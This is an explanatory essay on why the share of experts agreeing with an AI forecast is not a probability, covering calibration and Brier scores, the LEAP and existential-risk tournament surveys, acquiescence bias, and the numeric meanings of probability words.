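# Turning Agreement-Scale Expert Polls into Probability Estimates

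## Why the share of experts who agree is not a probability

Expert polls on artificial intelligence (AI) collect the views of researchers, forecasters and policy specialists on what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Many organisers write a statement about the future and ask people how strongly they agree with it. People answer on an agreement scale, also called a Likert scale, which usually runs from "strongly disagree" through "disagree", "neither" and "agree" to "strongly agree". The scale is quick to fill in, and people can use it without having a number in mind.

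A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for some development has to weigh the cost against the chance that the development happens, and "most experts agree" does not supply that chance. An elicited probability would. This is a number from 0 to 100% that an expert gives directly for a defined event. Many polls never collected these probabilities, so readers tend to use another percentage from the write-up instead. This is usually the share agreeing, meaning the fraction of respondents who tick "agree" or "strongly agree".

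### What a probability forecast has to survive

We can check probabilities against what happens, at least over many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven of them happen, her calibration on those ten is perfect. A colleague who gave 90% to the same ten events was overconfident.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The forecaster at 70% scores 0.09 on each of the seven events that happened and 0.49 on each of the three that did not, for an average of 0.21. Her colleague at 90% scores 0.01 on each of the seven and 0.81 on each of the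 three, for an average of 0.25, the same score he would have got by answering 50% every time.

The score also rewards honesty. A person who believes the chance is p but reports q should expect a score of p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Ticking "agree" gives no such incentive, because it provides no probability to score, so nobody can work out how wrong the answer was, whatever happens in 2030.

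### Three figures from one invented poll

In an invented poll, 20 attendees at the end of a workshop rate the statement "AI systems will be able to do all AI research and development without human researchers by the end of 2030". Three strongly agree, eight agree, four choose "neither", three disagree and two strongly disagree. The workshop's report might print any of three figures.

Readers are most likely to mistake the share who agree for a probability. Here it is 55%, because eleven of the twenty experts ticked one of the two agreeing boxes. This share is a headcount, so it would still be 55% if all eleven had ticked "strongly agree". It also groups the four people in the middle with the five who disagree. Leaving those four out raises the figure to 11 out of 16, or 69%, though no one's opinion has changed.

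The report might instead give a mean score. Coded from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", the 20 answers total 67 points, for a mean of 3.35. Averaging the answers this way is justified only if the step from "neither" to "agree" is as big as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", but the scale fixes only the order of the answers. The mean also hides how people divide. A very different workshop, with eleven attendees who strongly agree, one who agrees and eight who strongly disagree, would also average 3.35.

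The rescaled score subtracts 1 from the mean and divides by 4, which turns 3.35 into 59%. It is the easiest of these figures to misread as a probability because it also runs from 0 to 100%, but it measures how far along the scale the average answer lies. Reading it as a probability requires a conversion table, a list that assigns one probability to each answer on a scale: 100% to "strongly agree", 75% to "agree", 50% to "neither", 25% to "disagree" and 0% to "strongly disagree". The workshop attendees never agreed to this table, which treats three of them as certain that the statement will come true and two as certain that it won't.

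The attendees' average probability could be far from 55%. Suppose everyone ticked an agreeing box exactly when they thought the statement at least 50% likely. If the eleven who agreed all thought it 50% likely and the other nine all thought it 0% likely, the average probability would be 27.5%. If the eleven all thought it 100% likely and the nine just under 50%, the average would be almost 77.5%. Every average in between is consistent with the same ticks. Even the shared 50% cutoff is a generous assumption, because the form doesn't tell people to agree at 50%.

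### A percentage of people, printed as a chance

Professional forecasters have also confused a share of people with a probability, in a slightly different form. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to collect regular forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of the panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the results, initially described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

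Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the panelists predicted what share of the panel would pick a scenario, not how likely the scenario was. Someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will pick a scenario would both answer "30%". Bouchard compared this to election forecasting, where a predicted vote share of 55% is compatible with a 70% or a 90% chance of winning.

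The blogger titotal worked through the arithmetic soon afterwards in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025). An expert might think rapid progress is 23% likely, and expect the panel to declare progress rapid with 90% probability if it is and 20% probability if it isn't. The probability she gives to a verdict of "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above the 23% she gives to rapid progress itself. The share of panelists who will choose "rapid" is a third quantity. At least one respondent, a superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments), admitted that he had misread the question.

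The institute corrected its text, which now gives the 23% as a predicted share of panelists. It had worded the question oddly so that it could be scored, since people in 2030 may well dispute whether progress was "rapid", but anyone can count the panel's votes. That is a fair defence of the question, and titotal accepted that scoreable questions have their place, but it doesn't justify the original sentence. The 23% would equal a probability of rapid progress only under special conditions, for instance if each expert expected the panel to be unanimous and right, and then averaged correctly over the possible futures.

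### One group of people, two question formats

To measure the error in reading the share who agree as a probability, the same people have to answer both an agreement question and a probability question. Neither the invented poll nor the LEAP correction gives the size of that error. The best case comes from a survey after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters spent months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they mostly failed to change each other's minds.

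Between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers sent participants a follow-up survey. It asked them to rate the statement "AGI will arise within the next 50 years" on an agreement scale. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The survey also asked them for the probability of AGI by 2070, and 78 superforecasters and 59 experts answered that question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, presents the two sets of results side by side.

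| Group | Agreed or strongly agreed that AGI will arise within 50 years | Gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more | Median probability of AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 61% | 36% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 38% | 26% | 13% |

Treating the 61% of experts who agreed as a 61% probability would overstate the median expert's estimate by 36 percentage points. The same mistake with the superforecasters' share would overstate their median by 25 points. No single divisor would correct both groups, because the share agreeing is about 2.4 times the median probability for experts and about 2.9 times for superforecasters.

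If the same people answered both items, the table also gives the minimum share of experts who agreed with the statement despite giving AGI a low probability. Since 61% agreed and only 36% gave a probability of 50% or more, at least 25% agreed while giving less than 50%. Half of the experts gave 25% or less, so at least 11% (61 + 50 − 100) agreed while giving 25% or less. The agreement threshold, the lowest probability at which a person ticks "agree", was apparently well under 50% for many of these experts.

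"Apparently" is needed because the two items differed in more than format. The most serious difference is that only the probability question defined AGI, as a scenario in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or in which AI brings a comparably profound transformation. An expert who pictures AGI as something more modest could agree with the statement and give the defined version 20% without contradicting herself. Differences in definition can change answers by this much. During the tournament, forecasters also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Among those who later filled in the follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave this 21% by 2050, but gave the defined AGI only 13% by 2070. The median expert gave 45.5% and 25% respectively, though no more than 14 experts had answered the Bostrom question. Nobody can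 say how much of the gap in the table comes from the missing definition rather than the agreement format.

The difference in dates matters far less. "Within the next 50 years" ran to the end of 2072, two years later than the probability question's 2070 deadline. Someone who gives AGI a 25% chance by 2070 and spreads that probability evenly over the years would reach about 26% by 2072.

Accuracy earned no reward on either item, and participants answered without the team discussion used in the tournament. The elicited probabilities also show signs of carelessness. The median expert gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 10% chance that it would do so by 2100. Both cannot be right, because the later deadline includes the earlier period. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median chance of human extinction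 by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples such as a lightning strike for comparison. The 25% in the table is therefore imprecise, and so is the 36-point gap. Still, carelessness alone seems unlikely to push both groups so far in the same direction.

The group called "experts" also included specialists in nuclear and biological risk. Only 23 of the 59 worked on AI, and their median estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070 was 20%.

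The levels in the table are also out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that the tournament's participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the median year if that happens. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and 2047 as the year (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The definition had changed again, so these figures do not continue the old series. The 2022–23 survey is useful for measuring the gap between two ways of answering, but not as a current estimate of when AGI will arrive.

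### The order of work

A forecaster who has only the twenty ticks from the invented workshop can still get to a probability, but must take the steps in a certain order. The first step is to establish which event the attendees had in mind and what "agree" committed them to, because no number can be right until both are clear. The forecaster then converts words into numbers, starting with probability words such as "likely", which researchers have studied for longer, and going on to the agreement answers. The result is a converted probability, one that a forecaster calculated and no expert stated. Next, the forecaster corrects for the selection effect, the error that arises because the people at a workshop differ from the group they are supposed to represent. The forecaster should pool the attendees' separate probabilities, or combine them into one, only after this correction. Finally, the forecaster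 compares the pooled figure with probabilities that experts gave directly, looks at how accurate those have been, and decides how far a poll of twenty people should move an existing forecast.

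## Reading the question and what "agree" commits an expert to

A forecaster can turn an agreement answer into a probability only if the statement describes something that will either happen or not happen. Many poll statements don't, and arithmetic cannot repair them afterwards. Five questions help to decide whether a statement is worth converting:

1. Does it name an event, a date and a test of whether the event happened?
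2. Is it a forecast, or a recommendation about what someone should do?
3. Does it contain a probability word, such as "likely", or the word "possible"?
4. Does it make one claim or several?
5. What would a person mean by choosing the middle answer?

The statement in the invented workshop poll, that AI systems will be able to do all AI research and development without human researchers by the end of 2030, is fairly well worded because it makes a single forecast with a date and no probability word. But it doesn't specify how to judge whether the forecast came true. A company might own systems that could do all the work and keep its researchers anyway, and two well-informed people could still disagree in 2031 about whether the event had happened. The middle answer is also ambiguous. The four attendees who ticked "neither" may have put the chance near 50%, had no idea, or found "able to" too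 vague to judge. A conversion table that assigns 50% to all four is right only about those who meant 50%.

### Statements from real polls

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected of AI and its governance by 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that more than 80% expect AI governance to be fragmented and that 75% expect nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. Neither expectation comes with a way to tell in 2035 whether it came true. Governments already regulate AI in different ways, so some respondents may have been describing the present, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure leverage.

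One CFR result comes closer to passing. About 46% of respondents expect the ability to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, to stay with a few actors, while 54% expect it to spread to dozens of states and nonstate actors. Someone could count the developers in 2035, once "frontier" is defined. But 54% is the share of respondents who expect the spread, and by the arithmetic of the invented poll, it is consistent with any average probability from 27% to 77%.

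Recommendations are easier to spot. For example, Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts asked whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Other statements look like forecasts but only describe what an outcome would require. Brandt and Segal report that 64% of respondents think the Global South would receive meaningful benefits from AI only after a fundamental shift in how developers build it. A respondent can agree with that while thinking the shift almost certain or almost impossible.

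A probability word inside the statement changes what agreement means. Someone who strongly agrees that an event is "likely" is sure that its chance is fairly high, but not necessarily that it will happen. A 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence avoided this problem by putting the probability words in the answer options when it asked whether scaling up current methods would produce AGI.

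### A consensus that something is possible

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI research and development. Researchers from leading AI companies met forecasters, academics and policy specialists. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports "broad consensus" that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next, is possible and warrants preparation now. The attendees held "widely diverging views" on how likely this was.

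A forecaster can learn almost nothing from agreement that such scenarios are possible, because anyone who puts the chance above zero can agree. Agreement that they warrant preparation is slightly more informative. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, exceeds the cost of preparing. An attendee who thinks the loss would be 200 times the cost should therefore favour preparation at any probability above 0.5%, while one who thinks it would be five times the cost should favour it only above 20%. Both might endorse the same sentence, so a forecaster would need to know how each weighed cost against loss to work out even a minimum probability.

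The scenarios also combine several claims: AI research becomes highly automated, progress accelerates dramatically, and the resulting systems pose extreme risks. Suppose an attendee gives the automation a 60% chance, the acceleration 60% if the automation happens, and the extreme risks 60% if both happen. She might agree with each claim in turn, but her probability for the whole scenario is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

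Toner and colleagues also found that attendees easily talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Some pictured AI taking over a growing share of the work until human involvement falls towards zero. Others expected that each time AI automated one activity, progress would require some new kind of human contribution. Someone with the second view could expect AI research to be highly automated and very fast, with human researchers still at its centre.

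*When AI Builds AI* contains no vote counts. Toner and colleagues write that "most" attendees expect AI companies to use AI more and more in their own research, and that attendees were "generally supportive" of greater transparency, but they don't give numbers for these views or say how many people attended. They list 14 authors and thank six participants who could not help with the writing. The workshop came closest to a poll when attendees generated and ranked possible indicators of progress in automation, such as the size of the tasks that companies delegate to AI. The published list marks the indicators that seem most valuable and the ones that seem easiest to collect, but omits the rankings. Even with the rankings, readers could not infer how fast attendees expect automation to go. Toner and colleagues report no consensus even on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau.

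### The same claim, rewritten

An organiser who wanted a usable answer from such a workshop could drop the recommendation and ask about the first link in the chain:

> What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that by 31 December 2030 at least one AI company will have stated publicly that AI systems ran its model research for 90 days in a row, with no human researcher choosing or approving the experiments? If you have no estimate, tick "no estimate".

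This wording names an event and a date, and a public statement settles whether the event happened. It contains one forecast and no probability word, and respondents don't have to use a middle box to say that they don't know.

The rewritten question is about what companies disclose, but Toner and colleagues warn that a great acceleration could take place in secret. An expert who thinks there is a 20% chance of such a 90-day run, and a 50% chance that a company would announce it in time if it happened, should answer 10%. With a second question on how likely an announcement would be if the run took place, the forecaster can divide 10% by 50% to recover the 20%, provided that no company makes a false announcement.

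Organisers who want to keep an agreement scale can write the threshold into the statement, as in "There is at least a 50% chance that…". The result is still a headcount, but the share who agree is then the share of experts who put the probability at 50% or more, at least if they read carefully.

### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

Respondents may agree with even a good statement because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, whatever its content. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005) count more than a hundred studies that found acquiescence in some respondents, and they describe three explanations, each with some evidence. Some people are agreeable by temperament and dislike friction. Some take the statement to be the researcher's own opinion and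 defer to it. And some are saving effort, since people who check a claim hastily tend to look for reasons why it is true.

Researchers detect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, by dividing respondents at random and giving the two halves opposite statements. In a well-known example, one half read that individuals are more responsible than social conditions for crime, and the other half read the reverse. Without acquiescence, the share who agree with one statement should match the share who disagree with its reverse, so any excess agreement measures the tendency. A workshop of 20 people could try this, but with ten people in each half, a single answer moves the share by ten percentage points, so only a very large effect would show.

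The largest experiments on the subject compared agreement scales with item-specific questions, whose answers name the quantity itself. The agreement version might read "Before doctors decide on a treatment, they usually discuss it with their patient", with answers from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The item-specific version asks how often doctors do this, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) reports four such comparisons in the European Social Survey, which interviews random national samples, usually of 1,500 to 2,000 people. Respondents answered questions on the same topic in two formats, about an hour apart, and random subgroups received different versions.

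A statistical model uses the correlations among the answers to separate three sources of variation: people's real opinions, their habits in using a particular format, and random error. The researchers call the share from real opinions the question's "quality", which runs from 0 to 1.

| Subject | Countries | Quality of item-specific questions | Quality of five-point agreement questions |
|---|---|---|---|
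| How doctors treat patients (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.37–0.40 with "usually"; 0.18–0.20 with "rarely" |
| Whom the country should admit | 23 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.44–0.47 |

The fourth comparison, about people's jobs, used a scale from "not at all true" to "very true" instead of an agreement scale. The item-specific questions again had higher quality, at about 0.80 against 0.58–0.64. Adding more answer options didn't help the agreement scales, and an 11-point agreement scale on the effects of immigration scored only 0.21–0.32. The advantage wasn't simply due to asking the item-specific question first. When one subgroup answered the item-specific question about admitting immigrants a second time, at the same stage as the others answered the agreement version, the quality of their answers was still 0.76–0.77.

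In one exception, on whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, the item-specific question scored 0.21 and the agreement version with "usually" scored 0.48. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents didn't know what doctors conceal. Experts answering questions about AI in 2030 may well be in the same position, so the large advantage of item-specific questions in the table may not carry over to them.

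The cause of the gap is also uncertain. In the immigration experiments, most of the agreement scales' disadvantage came from habits of answering rather than random error. Those habits could come from acquiescence or from people's different but stable ways of fitting a judgment to the scale, and the experiments could not separate the two. A quality of 0.5 does not mean that half of those who agreed were acquiescing. In 2005, Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer also raised the possibility that people acquiesce mainly when they have no opinion, in which case another format would make their answers random rather than more accurate.

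Later evidence is more mixed. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, lists several studies that found higher quality in item-specific scales. But in *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers*, Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 64 people to one format or the other, and found that the agreement scale was more reliable and neither was more valid. The item-specific questions seemed to make people think harder, though on some of them people were more likely to favour the options presented last. The sample is too small to outweigh national samples from 23 countries, but the result is a reason not to assume that agreement scales are always worse.

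None of these respondents were AI experts rating forecasts. For a professor, deference to a researcher's higher status seems an unlikely reason to agree, but politeness towards the hosts of a workshop and haste at the end of a long day seem quite likely. A forecaster should expect the share agreeing to be somewhat inflated, but there is no published figure for the size of this effect among AI experts.

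### What "strongly" measures

Two people can tick "strongly agree" and mean different things. Saris and colleagues point out that for the statement "I am generally a happy person", some people use "strongly" to say that they are very happy, and others to say that they are very sure. In an AI poll, a strong answer might mean that the respondent thinks the event is nearly certain, that she has studied the matter and is confident the chance is around 60%, or that she thinks the subject is important and wants the organisers to notice. An expert who puts the chance of a disaster at 10% has a motive to tick the strongest box if a weaker one might look like indifference.

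The University of Chicago's Clark Center for Global Markets runs a long-running poll designed to separate a person's position from their certainty. It regularly sends statements about policy to a panel of prominent economists, who answer on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". "Uncertain" and "no opinion" are separate options, so a middle answer isn't confused with having no opinion. Each economist also rates their confidence in the answer from 1 to 10. The Center publishes the share choosing each answer twice, once with every vote equal and once with votes weighted by confidence.

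The panel has rated several statements about AI. One from 2017 was that, with labour market institutions and job training unchanged, robots and AI were likely to increase substantially the number of workers in advanced countries who are unemployed for long periods. It has no date, contains the word "likely", and depends on a condition that governments may not meet. A statement from 2023 was that the use of AI over the next ten years would harm the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers. This is better because it names a period, but the reader still has to interpret "substantial" and "earnings potential".

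The confidence rating describes how sure an expert is of her answer, so it can't be read as the probability of the event. An economist who agrees with the 2017 statement and rates her confidence at 8 out of 10 is fairly sure that higher unemployment is likely, which is different from giving it an 80% chance. Two economists might both put the probability at 70% but report confidence of 9 and 3, because one has researched the question for years and the other is guessing. A third might tick "uncertain" with a confidence of 10 because he is convinced that nobody can know. Weighting by confidence gives better-informed votes more influence, if the confidence is deserved, but the result is still a share of votes rather than a probability.

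### Believing something without a number

An expert who agrees that something will happen may never have considered how probable it is. Psychologists distinguish yes-or-no belief ("she believes that a Republican will win") from belief by degree ("she thinks there is a 70% chance that a Republican will win"). Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, tested when people use each description. In one experiment, 383 American adults read stories such as that of Adam, who believes his old friend John is innocent despite a rumour that John stole money from a charity. Some read that Adam was going by the evidence, and others that he wanted to be loyal. The odds that readers would describe a belief as yes-or-no were about 70% higher when it was based on loyalty or another value than when it was based on evidence. The difference remained after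 the researchers controlled for how certain the character seemed.

A second experiment tested the reverse inference. Participants read about two people who had answered a survey, one by flatly asserting a claim and the other by giving the same claim a 98% chance. One of the claims was that AI will never achieve human-like consciousness. Participants expected the person who gave a number to be more willing to change their mind given contrary evidence. These are judgments about other people's beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence that people hold beliefs in two different ways.

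In the first study of *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo asked 279 students to agree or disagree with 20 claims about politics, religion, morality and science, then to say whether each resulting belief was better described as simply true or as true with some probability. On average, the students chose the probability description for fewer than nine of the 20 beliefs, and they chose it most often for scientific claims. They were more likely to describe beliefs about what people ought to do as simply true. If AI experts are similar, a morally charged statement, such as one about whether AI endangers humanity, will get more answers that aren't based on a probability.

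The same research provides rare evidence of how probable people must think a claim is before they agree with it. After choosing a side, participants rated the probability that it was true, and about 9% of the ratings were below 50%. Some of these must be slips. The researchers had already removed four students for apparent inattention because their ratings averaged less than 50% for claims they agreed with. But the form described a probabilistic belief as one between 50% and 100%, which may have discouraged lower answers. Even so, 9% is far below the rate in the tournament's follow-up survey, where at least 25 in 61 of the experts who agreed about AGI gave it a probability below 50%. This suggests that the tournament gap came largely from the missing definition of AGI or the way people think about dates, and not simply from how people use the word "agree".

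### Believing the likeliest option

Philosophers disagree about how probable someone must consider a proposition to count as believing it. The Lockean thesis, as Douven and Rott call it, holds that a person believes a proposition if and only if they consider it highly probable. If ticking "agree" worked like that, every expert would have a high agreement threshold. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that everyday belief requires only thinking something likely, whereas asserting it requires close to complete confidence.

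Some defenders of weak belief go further and compare believing to guessing. Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, describes a race in which Ajax has a 40% chance of winning, Benji 38%, Cody 18%, and two outsiders the remaining 4%. "Ajax" is a good guess about who will win, although Ajax will probably lose. On the guessing view, a person may reasonably think Ajax will win. *Strong belief is ordinary* replies to Hawthorne and his colleagues and concludes that a demanding notion of belief is just as much part of common sense.

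How to interpret a poll answer depends largely on whether ticking a box is more like believing or more like asserting. An economist on the Chicago panel may hold herself to the standard for an assertion because her name appears beside her vote, but she might just give her best guess on an anonymous form.

On the guessing view, an expert's answer also depends on how she divides up the alternatives, because that determines which one is most likely. Suppose an expert gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2050, a 35% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100, and a 25% chance of arriving later or never. Asked when AGI will arrive, she would pick "before 2050". Asked whether she agrees that it will arrive before 2050, she may agree because she is still comparing the three periods, or, with the same 40% probability, disagree because she is comparing the statement with its denial, which she considers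 60% likely.

Experiments on raffles suggest that people respond to how the alternatives are divided. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* describes work by Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells in which a person holds 22 raffle tickets and others hold 56. The chance of winning is 22 in 78, or 28%, no matter how the other tickets are divided. But people felt surer of winning when several rivals held similar numbers of tickets than when one rival held many, and their decisions shifted accordingly.

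Some poll questions ask experts to pick the most likely option. More than 70% of the CFR respondents named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change in AI governance. Each of them might give an accident only a 30% chance of being the trigger, if the other candidates seemed less likely, and might doubt that much will change at all.

### Rating scales against the 0–100 scale

Worded or numbered boxes are not always worse than asking for a percentage. Ofir and Reddy (1996), in *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments*, measured people's uncertainty with a probability scale from 0 to 100 and two seven-point rating scales. The three gave similar results in two studies. The rating scales were at least as reliable, and the probability scale had more random error and more error specific to its format. Windschitl and Wells (1996), in *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, ran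 three experiments in which people expressed uncertainty in words such as "very likely" or in numbers such as "80% chance". The verbal answers were more sensitive to changes in the situations described and better predicted people's preferences and intentions. Windschitl and Wells think that numbers prompt people to reason by rules, while many real choices are more intuitive.

These are good reasons to use rating scales in a study of how people feel and choose. They don't settle the matter for agreement polls, because participants in both papers' studies rated uncertainty itself, while experts answering an agreement poll express it only through their response to a statement. Reliability also doesn't guarantee calibration, since it means only that a measurement gives consistent results. Suppose three events have true chances of 10%, 20% and 30%, and an expert always answers 40%, 50% and 60%.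 Her answers are consistent and correlate perfectly with the true chances, but she is badly calibrated because each answer is 30 percentage points too high. The expected Brier score can be written as p(1−p) + (q−p)², with p now the true chance, so this error adds 0.09 to her expected score on every event. A study of reliability wouldn't detect the error, because that requires comparing her answers with outcomes.

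Predicting choices is also different from estimating a probability correctly. In the raffle, a measure that tracks people's feelings will predict their decisions better than the 28% figure will, because their decisions depend on those feelings. But the chance of winning is still 28%, and feelings that suggest otherwise are wrong.

Organisers can ask for both a percentage and an agreement answer. One possible objection is that giving a number might change how people think about the question afterwards. Windschitl (1996), in *Investigating people's uncertainty without changing it*, tested this in five experiments. Before making a judgment or a bet, some participants estimated a probability in numbers, some did so in words, and others made no estimate. He had expected the numerical estimates to change what people did next, but the experiments did not support this. So asking for a percentage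 before the agreement answer probably does little harm, and organisers learn what probability each attendee who ticks "agree" assigns to the statement.

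## Putting numbers on words such as "likely"

A poll can ask respondents to choose from probability words such as "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" instead of rating how strongly they agree. These answers are easier to convert into probabilities than agreement ratings, because each word describes how probable the event is. However, people attach different numbers to the same word.

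*Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes an exercise from a training workshop at Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The instructor tells participants that in 1961, President Kennedy's military chiefs told him a CIA plan to topple the Cuban government had a "fair chance" of success. The participants then write down the probability they think "fair chance" means. Their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

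### Typical values for the main words

Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and calculated the average probability people assigned to each of 35 expressions. The averages rise fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%.

The surprisingly high average of 7% for "impossible" may come from arithmetic rather than language. Nobody can answer below 0%, so every loose or careless answer pulls the average up. If nine people say 0% and a tenth says 70%, the average is 7%. Similarly, such answers can only pull the average for "definite" below 100%. A median would be less sensitive to them.

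The averages also depend on who answered and in what setting. For 29 of the 35 expressions, results differed between studies by more than chance would explain. Some studies asked about medicine, others about banking or gambling, and about half gave no context. In eleven studies, the sample was made up of students.

Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, measured the meanings of 18 expressions in three ways. They asked which single number best represented each expression, which range of numbers fitted it, and which expressions suited each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%. The three methods gave closely matching typical values, and "probable" meant the same as "likely". But individual answers for "likely" in the study ranged from 50% to 95%, according to Vogel and colleagues.

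*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, by Ho, Budescu and colleagues, is the most useful source of values for a forecaster's conversion table. They worked with 34 Canadian intelligence analysts on a training course and 27 British analysts. The Canadians rated how well each of eleven probabilities (0%, 10% and so on up to 100%) could represent a word, and the British did a similar task. Each analyst's number for a word was the probability they rated highest. The table gives each group's mean, with the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, in brackets.

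| Word | Canadian analysts | British analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 28% (32) | 17% (18) |
| Very unlikely | 26% (26) | 18% (21), for "highly unlikely" |
| Unlikely | 37% (28) | 28% (22) |
| Even chance | 55% (18) | 50% |
| Likely | 73% (19) | 74% (10) |
| Probably | 75% (20) | 79% (10) |
| Very likely | 86% (11) | 83% (8) |
| Almost certainly | 88% (15) | 89% (17) |

The two groups nearly agree on "likely" and "very likely", but differ by eight or nine points on "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Among the Canadians, the standard deviation for "very unlikely" is as large as the mean. Since no answer can fall below 0%, some answers must have been very high, perhaps from people who misread the task. The groups are also small, with no more than 32 analysts rating any word.

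Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) found in *Verbal probabilities* that members of the public put "likely" at 73% on average when it appeared in a sentence and 75% when it stood alone. For "unlikely", the averages were 29% and 22%. A forecaster who needs one number for "likely" can therefore use about 74% with some confidence, but anything from 22% to 37% is defensible for "unlikely".

Wintle and colleagues also found that people disagree more about the meaning of negative words than positive ones. The standard deviation of participants' best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but only 13 for "likely" and "very likely". One possible reason is that a positive phrase directs attention to reasons the event might happen, while a negative phrase directs it away from the event without naming an alternative. Another is that people notice events that happen more than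 events that don't, so they get less practice at judging unlikely ones. The disagreement is a problem for AI risk research, because people polled about disasters tend to give the answers with the vaguest meanings.

It is less clear whether positive and negative words lie equally far from 50%. Reagan and colleagues found that positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except for those containing the word "chance". The analysts in the table instead put "likely" 23 or 24 points above 50% and "unlikely" only 13 to 22 points below it. A forecaster shouldn't assume that "unlikely" is 100% minus "likely", or that a correction that works for one group will work for another.

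### How well a number fits a word

A word can fit some probabilities perfectly and others only loosely, which a single value per word can't show. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) proposed describing each word with a membership function, which gives every probability a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the word doesn't describe the probability at all, 1 means it definitely does, and scores in between mean it does to some degree.

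Suppose an attendee at the invented workshop says that "likely" covers probabilities from 55% to 90% and fits 70% best. The simplest membership function gives a score that rises in a straight line from 0 at 55% to 1 at 70%, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 90%. Between 55% and 70%, a probability p scores (p − 55)/(70 − 55), so 60% scores 0.33. Between 70% and 90%, it scores (90 − p)/(90 − 70), so 80% scores 0.5. A second attendee might give 50%, 65% and 80% as the lowest, best and highest values. For her, 80% isn't "likely" at all, and she would use a stronger word. If both attendees tick "likely", the first may have 85% in mind and the second 55%.

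Vogel and colleagues describe earlier findings that individuals keep a fairly stable vocabulary of probability words, although these vocabularies differ a great deal from person to person. They also cite work in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants put 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them quite different numbers.

In an experiment at the University of Maryland, 29 students each chose seven phrases that covered the range from 0% to 100%. Together they chose 102 different phrases, 64 of which only one student used. The students then applied their phrases to 100 chances on a spinning wheel and to 100 real events, such as a cure for AIDS within five years. Phrases with the same rank in two students' lists usually covered similar probabilities, even if the words were different.

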